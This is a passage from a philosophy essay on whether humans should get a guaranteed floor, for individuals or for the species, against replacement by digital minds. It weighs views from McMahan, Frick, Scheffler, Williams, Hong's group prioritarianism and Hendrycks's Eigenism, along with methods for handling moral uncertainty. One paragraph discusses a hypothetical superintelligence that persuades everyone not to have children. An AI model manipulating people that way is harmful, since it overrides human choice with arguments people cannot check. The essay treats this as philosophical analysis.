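If Kagan is right that moral status rises with psychological capacities, the human level isn't special. McKeown also quotes David DeGrazia, who thinks we shouldn't be dogmatic about whether status is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees. One problem for the threshold view is that if there is a step up from sheep to persons, there could be another above persons. Our inability to describe that higher status doesn't rule it out, since a sheep couldn't describe ours.

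McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He thinks most people don't believe that humans are inviolable, since they would accept the killing of one innocent person to save enough others. If everyone agreed that the number was about a thousand, and supra-persons also lived longer and could have better lives, McMahan finds it not implausible that killing a human would be permissible to save 950 of them, or 900. It might also be wrong to kill one supra-person to save a thousand humans, and permissible only to save eleven hundred or more.

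These differences are small, but they could become much larger. If the number of beings that must be saved to justify killing a human fell in proportion to their status, it would be permissible to kill a human to save a single being that counted a thousand times as much. Humans might still be better off overall in a world with such beings, if the newcomers were kind and able enough to prevent most emergencies, but people want a floor in case they aren't.

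McMahan also argues that if humans had the same status as supra-persons despite the huge gap in capacities, threshold theorists would find it hard to explain why chimpanzees have a lower status than humans, since that gap is smaller. Membership of the human species doesn't explain it, because most people think killing human embryos and fetuses is easier to justify than killing adults. And if species did matter, supra-persons might be different enough to form a new species with a higher status than ours.

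A threshold theorist can say that chimpanzees lack an ability that humans have, such as answering to others for one's reasons, whereas supra-persons only have more of it. I think this is a good answer for most adults, but it fails for humans who never develop the ability. To cover them, the theorist needs something like Liao's appeal to kinds. But once status depends on what kind of being one is, one can ask whether there could be a higher kind. So including every human makes it harder to guarantee that the floor holds against every super-patient.

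McMahan objects to absolute prohibitions too, and a floor that no gain can justify breaching looks like one. He compares the mildest act that counts as torture with an act that is very slightly less bad for the victim and so doesn't count. If torture is absolutely wrong, nobody may do the first act even to prevent a catastrophe, though they may do the second. It seems arbitrary that such a small difference in harm should decide whether we may prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the same problem affects any absolute rule, including one against killing the innocent.

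A floor that is less than absolute can avoid part of this problem. McMahan's numbers are about killing someone to save others from being killed. A floor forbids trading humans away for gains, and most of the 38 trillion years in the earlier example are gains to minds that would otherwise not exist. Someone could allow killing one person to save a thousand others, of whatever status, and still refuse to allow any killing for gains. But it is sometimes unclear whether a benefit is a gain or a rescue. Giving more energy to a digital mind that will soon be erased without it looks like a rescue, while giving another thousand years of life to a mind that has already had a thousand looks more like a gain.

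### Not being killed and being kept alive

If wages fell to the cost of running a machine, people with only their labour to sell would starve, even if everyone respected their right not to be killed.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion shows how little a right to life might include. She argued that even if a fetus has a right to life, it has no right to use a woman's body to stay alive. McMahan rejects the argument because it would also seem to permit a woman to cause her fetus a lifelong injury whenever it would permit an abortion. But Thomson's distinction between a right not to be killed and a right to whatever one needs to live doesn't depend on whether her defence of abortion succeeds.

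Strong property rights would help some people. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and taking other people's as forbidden. Under such rights, humans who owned land or shares in computing firms would be safe and probably very rich. The rest would starve, and the same rights would stop a government from taxing the owners to feed them.

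A floor that protects each living person has to include a claim to the means of life, such as food, water, shelter and basic medicine, for people who can't get them in other ways. Kamm's definition of moral status allows for such a claim. *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs*, a bioethics paper, quotes her as saying that a being with moral status can "in its own right and for its own sake" give us reason to help it or not to destroy it. The claim has to be for enough to live on, because an equal share could be too small for a human. The resources also can't go wherever they would do the most good, since they might then sustain a digital mind for a year instead of a human for a day.

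This part of the floor has a serious difficulty. Any number of people can refrain from killing one another, but there may not be enough food or energy for everyone. If digital minds are persons, they also have a claim to the means of life, and threshold theorists in particular have no reason to rank it below a human's. Suppose one human and ten digital minds already exist, and there is only enough energy to sustain either the human or the digital minds. Both sides have claims to be kept alive, and if numbers break ties, the human loses.

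The person-affecting view is more useful here than it was earlier. On this view nobody has a claim to be created, so a government that limits copying before the energy runs out doesn't wrong the minds that never come into being. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would expect the law to step in, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the baby's needs. A similar bond for digital minds would ensure that each new one arrived with its own means of life. It would restrict existing minds that want to copy themselves, and it would have to be in place before the population boom, because afterward the new minds exist and have claims of their own.

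People who create digital minds and so push wages below what humans can live on take away the conditions in which those humans could feed themselves. Letting them starve then seems closer to harming them than to failing to help them, which is a reason for the creators to pay for the floor. This argument wouldn't apply if humans became unable to support themselves for an unrelated reason, so the general claim to the means of life is still needed.

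### Climate change and the last generation

Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and perhaps a reason not to if limiting it costs people alive now. Climate policy affects where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Like the child in Parfit's example whose mother wouldn't wait three months to conceive, the people living in 2200 after high emissions would otherwise never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, the emissions didn't make them worse off.

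Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict view for this reason, and that weaker views, such as giving extra weight to existing people, might be more popular. But extra weight doesn't guarantee anyone a floor. A better fix is to drop the requirement that a wronged person must be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Finneron-Burns notes that contractualism doesn't need it. Whoever is alive in 2200 will need food and a habitable place to live, and could reasonably reject a principle that let earlier people ruin both for convenience. On this version, everyone who ever lives has claims, even against people who died before they were born, but nobody has a claim to be born.

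This view has the odd result that a generation could meet all its climate duties by having no children, since there would then be nobody for the heat to harm. Some will find this absurd, but anyone who accepts that possible people have no claims should expect it.

The Last Generation case is this result with digital minds added, and it is permissible under the individual view. Neither the pain and death nor the trauma on Finneron-Burns's list occurs in it, and the other two reasons don't count. Narveson would agree, since he sees nothing bad in people freely deciding not to have children, even if humanity ends as a result. Under the individual view, the Remnant case is about as wrong as anything could be, because billions of people in it have the strongest possible complaint, and the survival of a breeding population doesn't answer any of their complaints.

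The permission holds only if people choose not to have children. If a government sterilised people or stopped them from having children they wanted, they would have objections of their own. The case of Torres's superintelligence, which talks everyone out of having children, is less clear. It uses only argument, but people may be unable to resist, or even check, arguments from something so much cleverer than they are.

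*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) gives a reason to think that even a unanimous, voluntary end to humanity would wrong someone. Earlier people sacrificed their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. An individualist can take this objection seriously because the people wronged are particular individuals. But it depends on the disputed view that we can wrong the dead, and it seems to me to support a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom succeeded if they did. He might also have hoped that his line would continue forever, but it is much less clear that his descendants owe him that.

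## Protecting humanity's continuation

Many people who accept that nobody has a claim to be born still think that humanity's end would be a terrible loss. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that the deaths alone can't explain this, because billions of people are going to die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them.

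A guaranteed floor for the human species needs a reason that applies to humans in particular. Total utilitarians object to extinction because it would prevent a huge number of happy lives, but that reason favours digital minds over humans if they produce more happiness from the same energy.

### Conserving something valuable

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts the reason based on happy lives with the reason that humanity has final value and the right response is to keep it going. He compares humanity to natural wonders and great works of art.

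Valuing something for its own sake doesn't always mean wanting more of it. Someone who loves a painting wants it kept safe, but has no reason to want ten thousand copies. Similarly, Frick can hold that the end of humanity would be a great loss without holding that we should create as many people as possible.

This lets Frick take seriously the Intuition of Neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. He discusses a well-known objection from the philosopher John Broome. Adding a fairly happy person and adding a very happy person are both supposed to be neutral, but the second is better, so "neutral" can't mean "exactly as good as before". It has to mean that the worlds with and without the added person can't be precisely ranked. But then adding a happy person while slightly harming somebody else could also be neutral, and the harm seems not to count.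 Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". If Broome is right, someone who harmed humans while creating a billion happy digital minds could claim that the result was no worse overall.

Mogensen groups Frick with G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist. Suppose a museum could melt down an ancient bronze and cast a slightly finer statue from the metal. A curator who valued the bronze would refuse. This attitude is a good answer to the utilitarian argument for replacement, which treats whatever exists as raw material for something better. But a curator might still give up the bronze for something much finer, or to save a life, so the attitude doesn't provide a floor.

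The more serious objection is that a small number of humans would be enough. Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humans should bring about their own extinction, by having artificial children instead of human ones, once artificial creatures could have much better lives and use resources more efficiently. He considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. One reply is that designers could make artificial creatures far more varied than humans. Another is that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of diversity.

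Frick can set these two replies aside because he values humanity itself, not its contribution to variety. But Shiller also says that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. He thinks that if preserving a species has value in itself, it is "unlikely to matter whether we sustain more than a fairly token quantity". This reply does apply to Frick, since conservationists who keep a few thousand tigers alive have saved the species, and the painting's admirer wanted only one painting.

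Frick might answer that what matters is human language, art and moral life, and that these need a large population. That seems right, but it only raises the number of people who must survive. The essay *‘Humanity’* suggests that most people don't think of humanity as just all living humans, but treat it more like a corporate body that is independent of its members. A floor that protected only humanity in this sense could leave nearly everyone unprotected, just as a company can survive after sacking nearly all its staff.

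### What the living need from later generations

Samuel Scheffler's argument starts from what living people care about. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Their own lives would be no shorter, yet most people would be horrified and would find much of what they do pointless. A researcher might see no reason to keep working on a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop, and an engineer might stop caring whether a bridge could survive an earthquake in the next century.

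In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. He argues that people go on valuing things although they know they will die, whereas the imminent end of humanity would threaten their ability to value almost anything. He doesn't deny that people are terrified of dying.

Scheffler also discusses a world in which everyone is infertile, an idea from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. That world is very close to the Last Generation case without the digital minds. If he is right about it, the living lose something important even though nobody kills them, so someone who cares only about individuals has a reason to want new generations.

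Digital minds weaken Scheffler's argument, because they could take over many human projects. They could continue a mathematician's work, which needs only readers who can follow a proof, though a cancer researcher's work needs human patients. Shiller argues that the last humans would not have to feel anguish or loneliness, since they would have one another and their "artificial progeny" for company. Whether those progeny would count as humanity is a separate question. Scheffler's argument depends on what the living would find consoling, and people who had grown up among digital minds might be content to leave the world to them.

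The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, meaning that they come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Humanity can't last forever, so prolonging the species only decides which generation is the last. Postponing the end is still worth something, just as postponing a death is, because every generation until then would have successors. But this is a reason for delay, and its strength depends on attitudes that could change, so it isn't stable enough to support an absolute guarantee.

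Scheffler's ranking also does not support the Remnant case. He compares the end of humanity with each person's own death, which people expect anyway, rather than with a massacre. The survivors of a massacre would have successors, but most of the people working on the cancer treatment would be dead.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He denied that there is any neutral standpoint, such as that of the universe, from which humans are more or less important than other creatures. He thought that humans matter to us because we are human, and that "it's a human being" could be a reason to help someone without any further fact about intelligence or self-awareness. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who come to know us well and decide that the world would be better without us. He thought a human asked to help them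 should ask which side he or she is on.

The same argument supports a guaranteed floor if super-beneficiaries take the place of the aliens. It is compatible with digital minds having equal or higher moral status, just as a mother can feed her own child first without thinking that other children matter less.

Shulman and Bostrom cite Williams for the view that a species may favour its own members over outsiders who deserve just as much. They note that states similarly spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But people once justified oppressing other human groups in much the same way, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

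Williams replied to this comparison that racists rarely offer "he's white" as a reason on its own. They falsely claim that other races are stupid or dishonest. Loyalty to humans involves no such claim, and someone can be loyal to humans while admitting that a digital mind is cleverer and kinder. This distinguishes the loyalty from most actual racism but doesn't show that it is justified, because a racist who gave up the false claims and appealed to bare loyalty would still be wrong.

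Shulman and Bostrom consider two other ways to defend special treatment. The first is that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so it wouldn't be surprising if we had different duties towards them. But this doesn't justify slighting an emulation (software that reproduces a particular human brain) or discounting a digital mind because it has greater needs than a human. The second is that we owe more to members of our own communities. Digital minds could be members too, as advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. A woman in Oslo may have closer ties to her AI assistant than to a farmer in Peru, so this principle could lead her to put the assistant first.

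The comparison with racism is more convincing for some uses of loyalty than for others. A group would have to justify demanding most of the world's new wealth for itself, but not refusing to be wiped out, even if its attackers could make better use of the land. Shulman and Bostrom themselves mention the common view that it is acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

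Loyalty can probably justify resisting extermination, but it has two limits as the basis of a guarantee. It gives digital minds no reason to respect the floor, because they aren't human and may be loyal to their own kind. The loyalty may also be to living people rather than to the species. In the Remnant case, a loyal human would surely side with the eight billion people, not with the plan to keep 40,000 of them.

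### Group prioritarianism

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, wants to protect humanity without relying on loyalty or on any value other than well-being. He also assumes consequentialism, the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the results are. He doesn't think other approaches are obviously wrong, but he would like people who accept these assumptions to be on humanity's side, because people convinced that humanity ought to be replaced could be a danger to humans.

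Hong first shows why this is difficult. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. According to a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, swapping the human for the ten digital minds always makes the population better. Making this swap 100 times would turn a future population of 100 humans into one of 1,000 digital minds and no humans, with each swap an improvement. If "better than" is transitive, the final population is better than all the earlier ones.

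A theory must therefore reject at least one of the swaps to justify keeping any humans, and Hong finds that the standard theories based on well-being reject none of them.

| Theory | What it counts | Verdict on each swap |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The sum of well-being | Better |
| Average view | Well-being per individual | Better |
| Prioritarianism | The sum, with benefits to the worse off counting for more | Better, because each new happy life still adds something |
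| Critical-level view | Each life's well-being above a set threshold | Better, unless the threshold is so high that it favours extinction anyway |
| Weak person-affecting view | Effects on particular people, along with other things such as the total | Can be better overall |
| Strong person-affecting view | Only effects on particular people | Neither better nor worse |

Only the last theory avoids this conclusion, because it holds that populations with different members can't be compared. But Hong wants a theory under which a world with no humans is worse.

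His solution is to count the well-being of groups as well as individuals. Suppose that a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears five units of well-being each per year, and a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans one unit each and wipe out the bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would still choose the reserve. Hong explains this as fairness to a worse-off group, so he doesn't have to treat biodiversity as a separate value. His formula for a population of digital minds and humans is:

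O(X) = g(wₛ(xₛ)) + g(wₕ(xₕ))

Here O(X) is how good the population is overall. Digital minds get xₛ percent of resources and humans get xₕ percent, and the functions wₛ and wₕ convert each group's percentage into its total well-being. The function g is concave, so each extra unit of well-being counts for less the more a group already has.

Suppose that g is the square root and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. The best split maximizes √(1000y) + √x, where x is the human percentage, y is the digital percentage, and x + y = 100. At the maximum, y is 1,000 times x, so humans get about 0.1%. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get 0.01%, the share that Shulman and Bostrom guessed. If g is the natural logarithm instead, the best split is 50:50 however efficient the digital minds are, because multiplying a group's well-being by 1,000 only adds a fixed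 amount to its logarithm.

A 0.1% share of resources would be plenty if digital minds had made the world thousands of times richer. But if the resources to be divided were only those that eight billion people live on now, 0.1% would support about eight million of them. Group prioritarianism would then favour getting rid of the other 99.9% of people, which is close to the Remnant case. Hong allows that there may be other reasons against killing people, but his theory doesn't include any.

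The square-root version also fails to give humanity a floor. In the 1,000-to-1 example, the best split scores 316.39 and giving everything to digital minds scores 316.23, so humanity's survival raises the total by only 0.05%. If wiping out humans left digital minds with 0.2% more resources than the original total, the theory would recommend it.

The logarithm would be much safer if past people didn't count. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite gain could make up for leaving humanity with no well-being at all. But Hong includes a group's past members in its total. He accepts that if two equally well-off people, one Egyptian and one not, both want a chocolate bar, we may need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived to decide who should get it. With past people included, humanity's total won't be zero after the last human dies, so the infinite penalty never applies.

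The theory also depends on how we sort minds into groups. If each individual is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds belong to one group, it becomes utilitarianism or something similar, both of which favour replacement. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are usually those that help to explain large gaps in well-being. Being a digital mind would explain why some beings were so much better off than humans, so the distinction between humans and digital minds looks relevant.

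This suggestion has a loophole. Someone could pick out the people who have as much well-being as Bob and claim special treatment for them. Hong replies that we can't decide which groups matter independently of our judgments about who should get what, and that nobody thinks Bob's group deserves extra help. He compares this with David Lewis's theory of statements such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit". On that theory, the truth of such a statement depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and our judgments about similarity depend partly on which of these statements we already accept. This is a fair way to refine a theory, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that humans should get a guaranteed share, because it relies partly on that judgment to decide which groups matter.

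Designers could also make many kinds of digital mind. If there were 999 kinds and each counted as a group, the logarithm would give humans a thousandth of the resources instead of half. Hong tries to prevent a world from counting as better just because it has more groups. Otherwise, he notes, someone could improve the world by slightly oppressing bald people, so that one group with 1,000 units of well-being became two with about 500 each. With square roots, the total would rise from about 32 to about 45. He therefore holds that worlds containing different groups can't be ranked against each other. He admits the ugly result that creating a group by oppression wouldn't make the world worse either. His rule also wouldn't protect humans once the 999 kinds existed, because all the options would then contain the same groups.

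### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, also takes well-being to be the only thing with value in itself, but he counts it according to how closely its owner is connected to whoever is making the decision. He begins with the question of what an AI should care about if engineers can copy it, split it or update it. His answer is that identity is a pattern of information, such as memories, values and relationships, which many beings can carry to different degrees. An agent with the pattern u should try to maximise:

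S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the well-being of being i, and c(i) is the fraction of the agent's pattern that i is credited with carrying. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between, for both humans and AIs.

He applies the formula to communities too. A city's pattern includes its laws, shared memories and mutual trust, and its officials are supposed to look after that pattern. He imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the public parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than ours. A utilitarian mayor might have to sell, but an eigenist mayor would refuse because the AI has no connection to the city.

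The weights depend on a rule for sharing credit. If the traits in a pattern are independent of one another, the rule is:

c(i) = (1/H) × Σ h(X)/n(X)

H is the total information in the pattern, measured in bits. The sum covers every trait X that i shares with the pattern, h(X) is the size of the trait in bits, and n(X) is the number of beings that carry it. If a trait takes up 20 bits of a 100-bit pattern, a sole carrier gets 20/100 = 0.2 for it. If 1,000 beings carry it, each gets 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002, and together they still have 0.2.

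This rule answers the argument that enough barely happy AIs would be worth more than humanity. Suppose that 1,000 people carry a community's whole pattern between them and each has a well-being of 10, so the community's score is 10. Then a million strangers arrive, each with a well-being of 1, who share only the 20-bit trait with the community. They get nearly all the credit for that trait, so its contribution falls from 0.2 × 10 = 2 to about 0.2. The score drops to about 8.2, and a trillion more strangers would hardly change it.

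But Hendrycks does this calculation for newcomers who are less happy than the people already there. If the newcomers have a well-being of 100, the same trait contributes about 20 and the humans' other traits add 8, so the score rises to 28. Digital minds that had learned language and general knowledge from human writing might well share a trait of this size. The credit rule limits how much large numbers can add to the score, but not how much intense well-being can. If the energy that keeps the humans alive could raise the newcomers' average well-being from 100 to more than 140, letting the humans die would raise the score.

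The rule also makes humans partly redundant to one another. Suppose someone kills 999 of the 1,000 people before any strangers arrive. The survivor's credit for the 20-bit trait rises from 0.0002 to 0.2, and if she is as well off as before, the trait contributes as much to the score as it did when everyone was alive. Hendrycks makes the same point about identical copies of an AI by comparing them to the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, where only shredding the final copy would be a cultural catastrophe. He means this to apply to software, but his formula treats language, biology and common culture in the same way, so a small remnant that carried these on would preserve everything humans share.

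A lone survivor would not preserve what a community's members don't share. Suppose a community of 1,000 people has a pattern of 100 bits. Everyone shares 20 of them, and the other 80 are private memories, friendships and skills, each belonging to one person and spread evenly. Killing 999 people would leave about 20% of the pattern, which Eigenism would treat as a disaster. If 80 bits were shared and 20 private, the survivor would preserve about 80%. So the verdict on the Remnant case depends on how much of a community's pattern its members share. Hendrycks says that stable value systems would filter out traits that everyone shares, which would make the loss look larger but leave less reason to care about the species as such.

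Hendrycks's own estimates for one person's pattern are less reassuring. He gives a spouse a weight of 0.093, an only child 0.085, a best friend 0.020, and all 8.1 billion strangers together about 0.007. Under these weights, which he offers only as illustrations, a person whose family and friends were all in the remnant would lose about a third as much of her pattern from the deaths of everyone else as from the death of her best friend. Hendrycks adds that we have stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because rules against cruelty protect everybody. That is true in ordinary life, but someone powerful enough to choose the remnant wouldn't need the protection.

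Hendrycks also offers an optional version that gives extra protection to people nobody could replace. It uses the logarithm of a person's well-being, ln(w), which falls to minus infinity as well-being approaches zero. He calls the result "the mathematical shadow of an absolute right". This would be an individual floor. But when he extends the formula to cover suffering, he replaces ln(w) with ln(w + 1), which is zero when well-being is zero, so the penalty for killing someone is finite and a large enough gain could outweigh it.

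### How small a remnant could be

Torres's range for the smallest lasting population, from about 150 people to about 40,000, resembles estimates of the crew needed for a hypothetical starship voyage lasting many generations. In 2002 the anthropologist John Moore simulated births, marriages and deaths in small groups and concluded that 150 to 180 people could go on reproducing normally for about 2,000 years. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith used population genetics to estimate how large a crew would have to be to stay healthy through a five-generation voyage, allowing for inbreeding, lost genetic diversity and at least one severe disaster. He put the minimum between 14,000 and 44,000 and recommended 40,000.

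In an idealised population with N breeding adults, about 1/(2N) of the genetic variation disappears by chance in each generation. With 50 breeders the loss is 1% per generation, and only 37% of the variation remains after 100 generations. With 500 breeders the loss is 0.1%, and 90% remains. Conservation biologists use similar reasoning for their rule of thumb that a population needs 50 breeders to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep its variation in the long term. Real populations need more people than this, because some are too old or too young to have children and some families are much larger than others.

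The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. A few hundred people might be enough to keep having children for centuries if nothing went wrong, but tens of thousands would be more likely to survive disease and accidents. Stored sperm and embryos could lower the number needed, as could digital minds that protected the group from disasters.

These figures concern only survival and genetic health. If Frick is right about why humanity is valuable, a species floor should also require enough people to carry on human art, science and moral life, which would probably take far more than 40,000. But even with a floor of a million, someone could kill all but one in every 8,000 people without violating it.

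A species floor of 40,000 people would do almost nothing to limit the replacement that the argument supports. In the 120-to-1 example, keeping 40,000 people alive for their remaining 40 years would reduce the digital years produced by replacing everyone at once by only 0.0005%, so a total utilitarian could accept the floor and still replace nearly everyone.

By itself, a species floor permits the Remnant case and sets no rules about how to choose the survivors or how they should live. A reserve whose keepers decided who had children with whom would satisfy the floor. If the survivors didn't want children, the floor would even give the keepers a reason to force them to have some.

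A species floor wouldn't protect each living person even if it required a population of eight billion. Any human could take the place of any other, so someone could kill a man of fifty without breaching the floor once a baby had been born to replace him.

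## Guaranteeing both by reserving a small share of resources

Each floor on its own leaves out something that many people want to protect. A species floor lets someone kill nearly everybody, and an individual floor lets humanity end with the people now alive. But if digital minds make the world rich enough, guaranteeing both may be cheap. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources:

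- humans get 100%
- super-beneficiaries get 100%
- super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%

A total utilitarian would rather give super-beneficiaries everything, but would find a split that leaves humans 0.01% of resources about 99.99% as good. Shulman and Bostrom think this split may also be more than 90% as good for humans as owning everything, because 0.01% of an economy with digital minds would be far more than humans have now.

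### How good 0.01% would be for humans

The 99.99% figure follows from arithmetic, but the 90% figure is a guess. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom never explain it. Presumably they think extra resources help people less the more those people already have. The post adds that Bostrom had doubts about this in an earlier paper, where he thought a rich future might offer expensive new ways to improve human lives.

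A rough model suggests that the guess is about right if well-being rises with the logarithm of the energy a person has. Suppose well-being is zero at 100 watts, roughly what food provides, and each tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount. A forum essay, *digital minds are most of what matters*, estimates that we could reach between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If there are 10²² and each gives off as much energy as the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, eight billion people would have 5 × 10³⁸ watts each, which is 36.7 tenfold steps above 100 watts. Cutting their share to 0.01% removes four steps and leaves 32.7, or 89% of the well-being. If well-being instead rose in proportion to resources, people would lose 99.99% of it.

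The amount there is to divide also matters. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 21 million watts per person, which is only 5.3 steps above subsistence. With 0.01% of it, people would have about 2,100 watts each, close to today's average use, but only a quarter of the well-being they would get from all of it. If the economy were no bigger than it is now, 0.01% would support about 800,000 people at today's average standard of living, and nearly everyone else would starve.

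For 0.01% of resources to give everyone today's average income, the economy would have to be 10,000 times its present size. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 35 years. Until then, people would need a guarantee of enough to live on, whatever share of resources that took.

### Moral doubt as a reason to share

Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a hedge against moral error. Suppose someone is 50% confident in total utilitarianism and 50% confident in a view on which only humans matter. She could score each option under each theory, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and average the scores.

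| Option | Total utilitarian score | Human-centred score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The 99.99% to 0.01% split | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

On these scores, the split is best for anyone whose confidence in total utilitarianism is between about 9% and 99.99%.

But scoring every theory from 0 to 1 hides how much is at stake under each one. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord study a method that preserves the stakes by multiplying the value each theory assigns to an outcome by one's confidence in the theory. In one of their examples, living people give up 10% of their quality of life for a century so that humans can settle 100,000 planets. If the theories agree about how much a benefit to a living person is worth, the gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss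 on a person-affecting theory. On this method, someone should then favour settling the planets if her confidence in the total view exceeds about 1 in 100 million. Greaves and Ord say that the total view "overpowers" its rivals in such cases.

Total utilitarianism would outweigh other moral views here too. The forum essay cites an estimate of 10⁵⁸ future minds but warns against taking it literally. If the estimate were right, 0.01% of resources would be worth 10⁵⁴ digital lives. Someone who gave total utilitarianism a one in a trillion trillion chance of being true would still expect to lose 10³⁰ lives by reserving that share for eight billion humans. So moral doubt doesn't automatically protect anybody. When moral views are weighed by expected value, doubt makes things worse for humans, because even people who reject total utilitarianism would have to act on it.

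Greaves and Ord themselves have some sympathy with people who reject the method because of such results. They don't think anyone should set cats on fire for fun just because there is a tiny chance that doing so is extremely good. Shulman and Bostrom cite their work and allow that some ways of handling doubt would give everything to super-beneficiaries, but they find it more plausible that, given our doubt, we should set something aside for existing humans.

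*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes ways to stop a one-in-a-trillion theory from determining the whole decision. One drops the most extreme scores before averaging the rest, and another uses the median score. These methods don't guarantee humans a share. If someone were 60% confident in total utilitarianism, the median score would be the total utilitarian one, and super-beneficiaries would get everything.

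Methods that treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation do better. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. Their preferred voting rule gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Suppose 95 delegates represent total utilitarianism and five represent a human-centred theory. If they all voted for what they most wanted, humans would have a 5% chance of getting everything and a 95% chance of getting nothing. Both groups should instead vote for the split, which raises the utilitarians' expected score from 0.95 to 0.9999 and the human-centred delegates' from 0.05 to 0.9.

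In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant give each moral theory a budget in proportion to one's confidence in it, and let an imaginary representative of each theory spend the money or trade. Their example is a donor, Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If her two representatives spent separately, one would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. The representatives do better by agreeing to buy malaria nets, which both theories value.

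Under this method, someone who was 1% confident that humans should come first would reserve 1% of resources for them, a hundred times the share Shulman and Bostrom suggest. The representatives could also trade with each other. A later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), points out that the total view values well-being equally whenever and wherever it occurs. Its representative could therefore give up the Solar System and the next few centuries in return for distant galaxies later on, which humans would hardly miss.

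How much to reserve depends on how confident one is. If humans get a share s and one's confidence in total utilitarianism is p, the scores from the table and the logarithmic model together give:

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 + log₁₀(s)/36.7)

This is highest when s is about (1 − p)/(84.5p). Someone evenly divided would reserve about 1.2% for humans, and someone 99% sure of total utilitarianism would reserve about 0.012%, which is close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure. Moral doubt is a good reason to reserve something, but the share it supports shrinks toward zero as people approach certainty in total utilitarianism, whereas a floor is supposed to hold even if they are certain.

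### Conflict and the lost fraction

People also disagree with one another and may fight. If the alternative were a winner-take-all fight between humans and digital minds, humans would do better to accept the split unless they had more than a 90% chance of winning. Digital minds would do better to accept it unless their chance was above 99.99%, even if fighting did them no harm. Shulman and Bostrom would add strong measures against extreme suffering to the agreement, even if humans had to give something up, because almost every moral view favors avoiding such suffering and humans can thrive without it.

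A strict maximiser will object that reserving 0.01% of all resources wastes an enormous amount, 10⁵⁴ lives on the figures above. Making the share smaller doesn't answer the objection, because leaving humans only the Solar System, one star in 10²², would still mean about 10³⁶ fewer lives. The objection is correct if only the total matters and the maximiser is certain to get the outcome she wants.

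If the maximiser isn't sure that super-beneficiaries will end up with everything, she should usually want the deal. Suppose the chance is 50%. If offering humans 0.01% raised the chance that super-beneficiaries get the rest to anything above 50.005%, the offer would increase the expected total. I think this is the best reply to her, but it works only while humans or their allies can still affect the outcome. A maximiser who already controlled everything would gain nothing from the offer.

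### Whether persons or the species hold the share

Reserving a share for "humans" leaves open who owns it. If each living person had an equal part that lapsed at death, the share could run out with the Last Generation. If humanity owned it collectively, 40,000 survivors of a massacre could inherit all of it, and each would have 200,000 times as much as if it were divided among eight billion people. Most readers would take Shulman and Bostrom's phrase "a greatly flourishing human population" to rule out the Remnant case, but the percentages they give are compatible with it.

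Bostrom and Shulman come closer to settling this in their later paper. They suggest three minimum levels, and think the case for each is plausible but weaker than the one before:

- Everybody gets access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option of developing into something "posthuman".
- Everybody gets at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
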